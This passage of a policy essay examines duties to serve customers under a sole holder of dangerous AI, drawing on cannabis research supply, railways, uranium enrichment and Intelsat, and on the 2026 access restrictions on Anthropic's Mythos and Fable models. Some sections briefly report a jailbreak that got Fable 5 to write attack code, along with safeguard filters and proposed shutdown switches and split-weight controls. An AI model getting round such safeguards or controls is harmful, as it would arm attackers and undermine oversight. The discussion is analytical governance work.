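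The DEA refused anyway in 2009 and confirmed its refusal in 2011. MAPS's *U.S. First Circuit Court Upholds NIDA Monopoly on Marijuana for Research* (2013) reports that Craker lost his court challenge in April 2013, almost twelve years after he applied. In another account, MAPS complains that the judges uncritically accepted the DEA's claim that the monopoly provided an adequate supply under adequately competitive conditions. MAPS was an interested party, but the administrative law judge was not, and he had found the supply inadequate after two weeks of testimony.

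Quality was also a problem. Reason reports that Craker and other scientists found the government's cannabis too weak and too uniform for research on medical uses. Researchers learn little about how a drug affects patients from a product unlike the one patients would take. The phrase "adequate supply" leaves unclear whether a large stock of an unsuitable product is enough. A sole holder of AI could exploit the same ambiguity by giving every university an older model with heavy filters. The holder would have served them all, but none could use that model to find out what an attacker might do with the newest one.

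The DEA announced in 2016 that it would register more growers. The First Circuit later noted that this was partly because of growing public interest in cannabis research. The DEA began registering them in 2021, twenty years after Craker applied. Craker and a research company also challenged the procedure behind the new registration rule but lost, according to Justia's *Craker v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2022).

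The railways' customers fared better largely because they could demand service. Union Pacific brought its chlorine question to the Board in February 2009 and had an answer by June, although the dispute over nuclear waste had taken about five years. Craker asked to become a producer himself, which meant asking the government to give up its monopoly, rather than claiming a right to be supplied. The agency that managed the supply could also turn researchers away, whereas railway law separates those two roles.

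The eventual remedy for cannabis was to allow more farms. A state that had banned all but one holder of a dangerous AI capability could not allow more suppliers without abandoning the ban. It would instead have to give researchers an enforceable right to be supplied, a quality standard for what they receive, and a deadline after which someone other than the holder decides on their requests.

### Where chlorine stops resembling AI

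The railway and its customer both want the chlorine to arrive safely. Most of the danger lies in the journey, so rules about tanks, speeds and routes can deal with most of it. Theft of model weights is a comparable danger, and an agency could write similar rules for guarding the computers that hold them. But those rules would not stop an approved customer from using the model to attack a bank.

Misuse by customers is more like the diversion of drugs, which the government tries to prevent by controlling who receives them. In the cannabis system, those controls left some researchers without supplies. The railway cases are therefore good evidence that a supplier can have a duty to serve while someone else sets the safety rules, but they provide little evidence about whether an agency could write a good test for admitting customers.

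Refusal also had different consequences for the railways, because nuclear waste that did not go by train would have gone by truck, which the Commission thought more dangerous. An applicant refused by a sole holder has no other lawful way to get the capability, so the refusal may reduce the risk. That makes it easier to defend on safety grounds, but it also increases the hardship for an honest applicant.

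The greatest difference is that chlorine does not change, so an agency can study it once and write rules that remain useful for decades. Suppose instead that an agency writes rules in January for a model that finds flaws in business software, and in June the holder finishes a successor that can also take over the controls of a power station. The holder could correctly say that the agency wrote its rules without knowing about this ability, which is close to one of the grounds on which *Conrail* allows a carrier to ask for stricter measures. It could make the same argument after every release.

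A rule modelled on the railways' power to declare an embargo could let the holder suspend access to a new ability at once, provided that it sent its evidence to the agency and the agency had to decide within, for example, sixty days. The suspension should also apply to the holder's own commercial services. Otherwise a holder that released a new model every two months could keep its competitors permanently one model behind.

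A legislature could also make the service more like chlorine by defining it narrowly. The duty might cover only hosted tests of software that the customer has proved it owns, with the holder returning a list of flaws and suggested repairs. An agency could write reasonably complete rules for that service and add other services as it came to understand them. This approach would suit banks and hospitals, whose needs are easy to describe in advance, much better than researchers, who often want to try something nobody has anticipated.

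## What happened when states depended on one supplier

The Surface Transportation Board can order a railway to carry a cargo it has refused, because Congress has authority over both. A foreign ministry that relies on an American model has no comparable body to appeal to if the US government cuts off its service. Governments have faced this problem before. Until the 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium used by power reactors outside the Soviet bloc, and from 1964 an American company managed Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network. Both suppliers worked under rules against discrimination.

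### Uranium enriched for a fee

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the part that sustains the reaction in most power reactors. Most reactors need around 3%, so someone has to enrich the uranium first. A plant that can do this can also make material for bombs, so governments guard the technology. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission owned three huge enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, that it had built for the weapons programme. Britain and France had much smaller ones, mainly for their own weapons.

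In 1964 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the Commission enrich customer-owned uranium starting in 1969. If the plant left 0.2% uranium-235 in the waste, a customer who wanted one kilogram of 3% fuel delivered about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium and paid for 4.3 units of "separative work", the industry's measure of enrichment effort. At the early price of $26 a unit, the fee was about $112. The arrangement resembled hosted access to an AI model, because the customer received the product and the supplier kept the machines.

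The Act set terms much like a utility's. Prices had to be nondiscriminatory and, after a further amendment in 1970, had to recover the government's costs over a reasonable period. But the ban on discrimination protected only domestic customers. Foreign customers had to pay at least the domestic price, with no upper limit, and they qualified only if their government had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. In practice the Commission charged everyone the same, but a foreign utility would have had little legal protection if the Commission had stopped doing so.

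The Act did not require the government to build more plants either, and the Nixon administration wanted private companies to build the next one. In 1973 the Commission began asking customers to commit about eight years before their first delivery. In mid-1974, having promised all its expected capacity, it stopped signing new contracts and left some foreign customers with only conditional ones. Price rules were no help to a utility that could not get a contract. As with Nachbar's common carriers, a supplier can run out of capacity even if it treats its customers equally.

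Congress then changed the conditions for customers who already had contracts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required most of them to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. It also directed the president to renegotiate older agreements so that customers would need American consent before extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Shipments to most of Western Europe paused until Euratom, the region's nuclear energy community, agreed to talks.

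India had the most to lose because it had agreed in 1963 to use only American fuel in two reactors at Tarapur, in return for a US promise to supply them for thirty years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and later refused the new inspections. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted against sending more fuel. President Carter overruled it, the House of Representatives tried to stop him, and the Senate allowed the shipment by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the United States and India agreed that France would take over the supply.

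India came within two votes of losing the shipment despite having a signed promise. It could have argued in an American court that the United States had broken a contract, but no American court would have ordered an export that Congress had forbidden. Congress also had a serious reason for changing the terms, because India's test had shown that a civilian nuclear programme could lead to a nuclear explosive. The government of a sole holder could find a similar reason whenever a model gained a dangerous new skill.

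### Did unreliable supply create the competitors?

The Commission's decision to close its order book probably did not prompt other states to start their own enrichment projects, at least at first. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, the same year South Africa announced its own enrichment process. France launched Eurodif in 1973 with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. All of these projects predated the closure, and their founders had other motives. The Urenco countries had been developing centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the American plants did, and hoped to sell the service. France had wanted nuclear independence since Charles de Gaulle's presidency. South Africa's plant later produced the uranium for its bombs.

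Some of the founders may have seen the shortage coming, since the tougher contract terms of 1973 were a clear warning. But the closure probably did more to send customers to the new suppliers than to cause their founding. The best example is Brazil, one of the countries with conditional contracts, which agreed in 1975 to buy reactors from West Germany in a package that included enrichment technology. But Brazil also had an older motive, since it had tried to buy German centrifuges in the 1950s.

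Price also drove customers away. The American charge rose from $26 a unit to nearly $140 by 1984, while inflation alone would have raised it to about $74. A utility that switched to Eurodif in the 1980s might have done so because it was worried about Congress or because it wanted a cheaper supplier.

The strongest customers started building their own plants while American enrichment was still cheap and dependable, so the decisions of 1974 and 1978 seem to have sped up a change that had already begun. This suggests that good service may not be enough to reconcile states to a sole holder of AI. If those customers had been forbidden to build plants, as states would be forbidden to build rival AI models under a ban, India could not have turned to France.

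Fuel customers also had time to negotiate after a cut-off, because a utility can store spare fuel and a reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside it. Customers with hosted access to an AI system have no such reserve, and they lose access as soon as the holder closes their account.

### A satellite system in which customers had votes

Intelsat gave its customers a say in how the supplier behaved. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, but chose partners largely because of the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and his government wanted to reach developing countries and keep them from becoming communist. The likely alternative was a network owned by AT&T, which would mainly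 have served rich countries.

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962 to find foreign partners. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of it and the public the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

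Votes depended on use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members, including some Europeans. If the members could not agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

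The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system and because the Americans promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff.

The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), promised much broader access than the uranium law had. Intelsat had to offer international public services "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world" and charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. The operators that invested in the system set the rules for capacity and charges, and an assembly of member states, each with one vote, reviewed those rules for discrimination.

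Intelsat customers outside the membership were entitled to the same rate as members, but they had no right to a ruling if they complained. They could complain through Intelsat's board to the meeting of investors, which could only consider the complaint and express its views. Member states could take their own complaints to the assembly.

Intelsat could keep its promise fairly easily because serving another country posed little danger. The members had to approve each earth station that connected to the satellites, but engineers could test an earth station much as they tested telephone equipment after *Carterfone*. The treaty also barred military use of the system for specialised services such as navigation. Intelsat's record is therefore good evidence that many states can share a strategic service at equal prices, but it provides very little evidence of how they would decide which customers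 are too dangerous to serve.

### How the single system ended

Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The interim agreements had ruled out regional competitors, but the 1971 treaty allowed members to set up separate systems after a review. The assembly's findings were only recommendations, so a determined member could ignore them. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and Intelsat lost more business to its own members' domestic and regional satellites, and later to undersea cables.

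The United States originally insisted on a single system. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private American competitors to Intelsat were in the national interest, and the FCC conditionally approved some the following year. By 2000, more than 200 commercial satellites were operating in geostationary orbit, and only nineteen of them belonged to Intelsat (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown*).

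Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries during these years, and the equal-price rule unexpectedly extended those cuts to poor countries with no other supplier. Forethought lists this as one reason why rich members stopped supporting the organisation. A sole holder of AI would have no competitors to force the first price cut, so the rule would help its weakest customers less unless a regulator reviewed the prices.

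The United States had given developing countries equal access for as long as it saw a strategic benefit in doing so, and the end of the Cold War also gave it less reason to court them. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise, and the members' assembly also voted for privatisation. A private company took over the satellites in 2001, and investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005.

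### A supervisor funded by the company it supervises

The members preserved part of the promise by keeping a small intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, to supervise the private company. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) sets out three duties for the company: to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, to serve customers who depend on it as a lifeline, and to give everyone a "fair and equal opportunity" to use its system. ITSO enforces these duties through a contract with the company, the Public Services Agreement. ITSO's task is to supervise access when capacity is commercially available, which again falls short of requiring the company to add capacity.

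In 2005 many developing countries worried that the new company would go bankrupt, or that the US government would make it disconnect "rogue states". Katkin thought both were unlikely. He argued that the company's commitments would survive a bankruptcy, that American law strongly protected service to every country, and that US membership in the World Trade Organization would make it hard for Congress to change that law.

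The worry about bankruptcy turned out to be reasonable. Intelsat entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2020 and claimed it could reject the Public Services Agreement like an ordinary unfinished contract. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), prepared for a working group of its members, reports that the company did not escape its duties, but that nobody settled whether it could legally reject the agreement. ITSO's *Convening letter AP 42* (2025) puts a new analysis of that question on the agenda for the members' assembly in autumn 2026.

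Even before the bankruptcy, Intelsat had weakened its supervisor in a simpler way, by cutting its funding. Under the agreement, Intelsat pays ITSO's budget, and the two negotiate the amount in good faith. According to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), a report by its director general, annual funding had reached about $1.8 million by 2019, when Intelsat cut it drastically without ITSO's consent. ITSO began arbitration, which used up its reserve for disputes, and the bankruptcy prevented a final decision. Several member states donated about $111,000 to keep ITSO running.

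In July 2025 Intelsat offered ITSO $999,000 for the year on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, against an approved budget of $1.355 million, and missed the first payment. The satellite company SES bought Intelsat that month. In December SES agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year for three years. This is an improvement, but it is below the approved budget for 2026, makes no allowance for inflation and does not refill ITSO's reserve. ITSO admits that it has no clear legal basis for demanding a refill. The company could underfund its supervisor even though a year of ITSO's funding is about 0.04% of the $3.1 billion that SES had offered for Intelsat.

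The working group also found that ITSO had no effective way to enforce the company's duties. The agreement contains no financial penalties, and arbitration is useless if ITSO cannot afford it. Any change to the agreement needs the company's consent. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026) advises members to let relations with SES develop before proposing amendments, partly because SES has no strong reason to consider any. That is sensible, given how little leverage ITSO has. A similar body that supervises the satellite company Eutelsat has amended its agreement seven times since 2001, but Eutelsat was cooperative.

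ITSO has even less power over governments. Its members regard certain satellite positions as their common heritage, but individual states, chiefly the United States and Britain, license the company to use them. In 2007 the members approved a treaty amendment to keep these positions under the access principles if the company gave them up or went bankrupt, but it did not take effect until January 2017. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2018) records that a licensing state gave up one of the positions four days before the amendment took effect. The timing does not prove that the state was trying to avoid the new rule, but ITSO could not have stopped the state from giving up the position.

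A licensing state must now consult ITSO before it tells the international telecommunications authorities about certain changes. ITSO has thirty days to object and can ask for a meeting, after which the licensing state makes the decision itself.

The strongest protection for Intelsat's customers comes from the US regulator, the FCC. Since 2008 it has required, as a condition of certain satellite licences, that Intelsat and any successor remain bound by the Public Services Agreement. The FCC (2025) kept those conditions when it approved the sale to SES. ITSO had also asked for a better approach to its funding, but the FCC replied that the sale did not change the existing arrangement. Intelsat has a strong reason to comply with the conditions because the FCC can threaten a licence worth far more than ITSO's budget, but they protect other countries only as long as the US government wants them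 to.

### Nobody above the supplier's government

Foreign customers for uranium and satellite services had some protection against the supplier but hardly any against the supplier's government. The Atomic Energy Commission could not set its prices freely, but Congress could change the conditions of supply. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same, but the United States could approve competitors, demand privatisation and decide how to license the satellites. A treaty can make such conduct unlawful and give other states a basis for complaint, but it cannot provide a court whose orders the American government would have to obey the way a railway must obey the Surface Transportation Board.

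Foreign customers did better when they had something to bargain with. Developing countries could offer their allegiance, which both sides in the Cold War wanted. India could turn to another supplier, and Europe could build its own plants and satellites. An enforceable ban on rival AI models would prevent excluded states from switching suppliers or building their own models, so they would need rights they could enforce even if the holder's government violated them.

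### Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill nevertheless think Intelsat is a good model for an international project to develop AGI. They argue it shows that states can quickly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value together. The founders took only two years to agree on the organisation, because a small group negotiated and left the hardest questions for later. Weighted votes kept the Americans in control while giving their allies some influence. Forethought also notes that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

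This is a strong argument that the founding members might agree to such a project, though it offers much less to everyone else. The 2025 report suggests that outsiders might get limited access or a share of the benefits, but it leaves membership, votes, benefit-sharing and enforcement to future work, so a non-member could not yet demand anything under it.

The comparison also has a weakness, which Hadshar and MacAskill partly acknowledge. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected American dominance to fade before the renegotiation, and it did. If advanced AI speeds up its own development, the leading country's advantage could grow instead. Its partners would then be in a weaker position at the second negotiation than at the first.

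MacAskill filled in many of the missing details in 2026. In Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the project. Eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Later members could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing". To qualify, a country outside the project must not train models above a set size without permission, and must not attack members, including by hacking them.

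Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. It would also receive a share of the profits, promises that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and the right to buy hosted access to whichever models the project chose to open up. That discretion leaves the same loophole as the promise of an "adequate supply" of research cannabis.

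Most decisions would need a simple majority. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could make these decisions alone. Its actual share would probably be higher, because companies could buy shares but not vote with them. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a major decision.

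The draft treats enforcement as a major decision. If the United States broke a promise to a non-member, the other members would not have enough votes under these numbers to enforce it without American support. The same rule would stop the United States from imposing a major decision alone, which is more protection than Anthropic's foreign customers had against the US government's order of June 2026. Whether a country is in good standing is also a major decision, but the draft does not specify what happens when neither side has two-thirds. If a newcomer needed a vote in its favor, the United States could keep it out indefinitely.

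In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. These measures are more promising than ITSO's arbitration because they would not depend on an American court or on the company's money.

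However, a shutdown switch cannot force anyone to provide a service. Suppose Washington blocked a hospital in Kenya from using the model. Canada could threaten to shut everything down, but its own hospitals would lose the model too, so a threat made over a single customer would be hard to believe. Kenya, as a non-member, would have no switch. It would also have given up training large models to qualify for access, so it would have less to bargain with than before it agreed.

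### Buying shares in the holder

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes using ordinary company law. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In the version with a single company, the host government would help it get ahead and would hold back its rivals. Bostrom thinks established property rights may prove more robust than a new international organisation, and that wealthy and powerful people would defend a company they partly owned.

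A foreign government would have several ways to influence the company. It could vote its shares, regulate the company's products at home, or lobby Washington. It might be able to invoke an international agreement, or sue in an American court if the company neglected a legal duty to pursue a public benefit. As a last resort, it could seize any of the company's data centres on its territory.

Foreign shareholders might have little voting power. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of share with one, ten and a thousand votes each. A foreign fund with 200 million ordinary shares would have 200 million votes, while founders with one million of the most powerful shares would have a billion. More importantly, shares carry a claim to dividends but no right to be a customer. A government could earn large dividends from the company while its hospitals were unable to use the model. Bostrom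 accepts that the host government could block sales abroad, and thinks this might lead rivals such as China to continue their own projects even if they had invested heavily in the company.

Shared ownership may still make exclusion easier to accept. If the United States nationalised AGI, about 96% of the world's people would have no stake in it, whereas Bostrom's scheme would let many of them own a small part. The scheme would also cost less to set up than a new treaty organisation. But it addresses complaints about who gets the profits, and a state that fears cyberattacks needs the capability itself.

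For enforcement, Bostrom offers a more flexible version of the shutdown switch. Several countries would each hold a digital key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the machines would stop only if at least six countries stayed silent. A government with a complaint of its own would therefore have to persuade five others to give up the service as well.

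Seizing a data centre is the only one of these remedies that might restore the service a country had lost. It would work only if the data centre held a usable copy of the model, and the country would then become a second holder. MacAskill's plan to encrypt and divide the weights would prevent the country from becoming a second holder, but it would also leave the country without a model to run on the seized computers.

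## How access to restricted AI models was decided in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic chose who could use the model instead of putting it on general sale. Over the following months Anthropic, its competitor OpenAI and the US government made many more such decisions. No law obliged either company to serve anyone, but these decisions can be compared with the duties of carriers and utilities: to publish their conditions, give reasons for refusing service, give notice before ending it, treat similar customers equally, and have someone independent hear complaints.

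### Access by invitation

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed eleven partners who would use the model to repair important software, including Apple, Cisco, Google and the Linux Foundation. It also mentioned more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It published these prices but not the conditions for joining. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing scheme. Other organisations needed an invitation, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

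Anthropic came closer to publishing a criterion on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

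This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because repairing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. The first fifty or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But an applicant cannot tell whether it qualifies if the test is Anthropic's own estimate of the damage an attack would do. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and the 200 it had admitted were at most about one in a thousand of these.

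OpenAI vetted applicants for a similar programme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a request for code that exploits a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write it. The version for approved defenders writes the code but doesn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, does both. Users of the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing. Taking applications is closer to a utility's practice than inviting users, though OpenAI still decided whom to approve.

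### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, diverted risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either version. Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

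Customers had no notice, and Anthropic could tell them little about the reasons for the suspension. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

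Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that the government feared a group linked to China had already used the model.

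These concerns call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better filter, but it would deal with a suspect partner by removing them. The jailbreak also does little to explain the ban on Mythos 5, whose approved users already faced fewer safeguards. With full written reasons, Anthropic would have known which concern to address.

Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code as the jailbroken Fable 5. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 because of this jailbreak denied attackers very little, and the order would probably fail the test of proportion that Judge Wald applied to special trains. But Anthropic is an interested party, so an independent body would have had to repeat its tests.

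The department's legal power was doubtful too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it restricted every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

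Some users kept access after the shutdown order because they were still using the April preview and the order named the June models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Dragos and ENISA were treated differently because they had been promised different versions. Under a duty of equal treatment, a supplier would have to show a relevant difference between the two.

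### A list of approved Americans

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Semafor, an annex to his letter listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. GovConWire cites a report that the department did not say how many organisations it had approved or what criteria it had used. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements.

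The exemption covered the listed institutions' foreign employees, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 but an equally qualified one at ENISA could not. The government might have defended this difference by citing the reach of American courts, as the holder did with the Brazilian bank. But a duty to serve that bound only Anthropic would not have required the government to explain why live monitoring was not enough.

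On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes these partners as approved by the government, but OpenAI said only, in a statement Mayer Brown quotes, that it had "shared" their participation with the government. A company left out of the group would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or to the government.

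The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. None of these promises gave customers a right to notice or a hearing if the government issued another order.

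Direct negotiation ended the dispute in eighteen days, whereas Enel X spent more than six years in litigation before getting a ruling against Google. But negotiation was open only to people with access to the negotiators. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person, and a small security firm probably could not have arranged such a meeting.

Anthropic had called on 12 June for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own selection of partners would not have met that standard. A government that bans a product should have to explain itself more fully than a company choosing customers in a competitive market. But if the company were a sole holder, refusing a customer would have much the same effect on that customer as a ban.

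### Europe's wait for Mythos

Foreign partners did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Anthropic restored it for the approved American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the US government about the others.

ENISA waited until September for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported on 2 June that NATO and ENISA had received access to the preview. But newcomers still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) says Anthropic had promised ENISA access to Mythos 5 three months before it arrived. ENISA may therefore have lost only promised access in June, not access it was already using.

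The European Commission first responded by appealing for cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner for digital policy, wrote on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) also quotes the head of Bitkom, a German industry association, who complained that Europe's access to the strongest models depended on American goodwill.

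On 7 July the Commission published an action plan for AI and cybersecurity. It consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The Commission had few alternatives, because no European law entitled ENISA to use Mythos and the Commission thought Europe lacked the data centres it needed to become more independent.

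On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). This was ten weeks after the department lifted its controls. It is unclear how much of the delay came from Anthropic, the US government or the Commission's own negotiations. By 10 September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had not yet given ENISA access to.

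A duty to serve would have entitled ENISA to a decision by a deadline and a written reason for any delay. It would also have had to specify who was responsible for the decision, because otherwise the holder could blame its government for a refusal, and the government could reply that the holder was free to choose its customers.

### The October admission test

Anthropic published much fuller conditions on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to cover its strongest models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

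| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

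An applicant must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain protections. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable certificates, and recent evidence of its work, such as a client's reference. It must also carry out background checks and control the devices its staff use. A regulator could write conditions like these into an admission test, and a firm can find out in advance what to prepare.

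The admission criteria do not create a duty to serve, because an applicant that meets them has no right to be admitted. Anthropic warns that fitting one of its descriptions does not guarantee approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to anyone outside the company through the programme. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under a duty to serve, someone outside the company would later check whether the customer had broken them.

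The US government helps to review every application for Specialized Access. A French electricity company that wanted to test its own grid at this level would therefore need to satisfy Anthropic in a review involving a foreign government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier automatically, so an organisation that Anthropic invited in April has an advantage over a similar one that first applied in October. The later applicant must also show that Red Team Access would not be enough.

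Anthropic also competes with some of its applicants. Its product Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that Claude Security could now use Mythos 5, and that other companies' security products would get it soon. The safety argument for such products is good, because customers receive a list of flaws or repairs and cannot tell the model to write an attack, but it applies equally to a competitor's product with the same limits. A rule like British Telecom's would have required Anthropic to give competitors' products access to Mythos 5 on the same timescale as its own.

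Under the October rules, a security company needs separate approval for each product it builds on the restricted models. It cannot yet offer a product that lets customers instruct the model directly. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could have approved Claude Security and its competitors through the same process.

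### A refusal for commercial reasons

Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off Windsurf in 2025 were scarce capacity and, later, the start-up's reported sale to OpenAI, not danger. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call this a kill switch against a competitor and note that many other companies face the same risk. Nine out of ten start-ups in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, were building their businesses around AI, and nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models.

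Under a duty to serve, Anthropic would have had to show that capacity was short and that it was rationing all similar customers by the same rule. The second explanation, that the customer might be sold to a competitor, would probably have failed, because a possible sale has no bearing on the cost or safety of serving the customer. Anthropic could reasonably have worried that OpenAI would use Claude's answers to improve its own models, but a contract term or a limit on use might have addressed that.

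A company with a similar motive for refusing someone a restricted model could instead cite a missing certificate or a suspicious request. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. Its first Glasswing partners included Google and Microsoft, so it was willing to give the model to competitors. But both maintain software that much of the world depends on, and a start-up like Windsurf has much less to offer in return for access.

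### Access for researchers

Researchers could check the safeguards before a release only if Anthropic involved them. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In the statement, Anthropic neither named the private organisations nor explained what they could publish.

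When the controls ended, Anthropic also invited security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Any customer could look for jailbreaks, since Fable 5 was on general sale, but Anthropic would review the reports itself. Only approved users could test Mythos 5.

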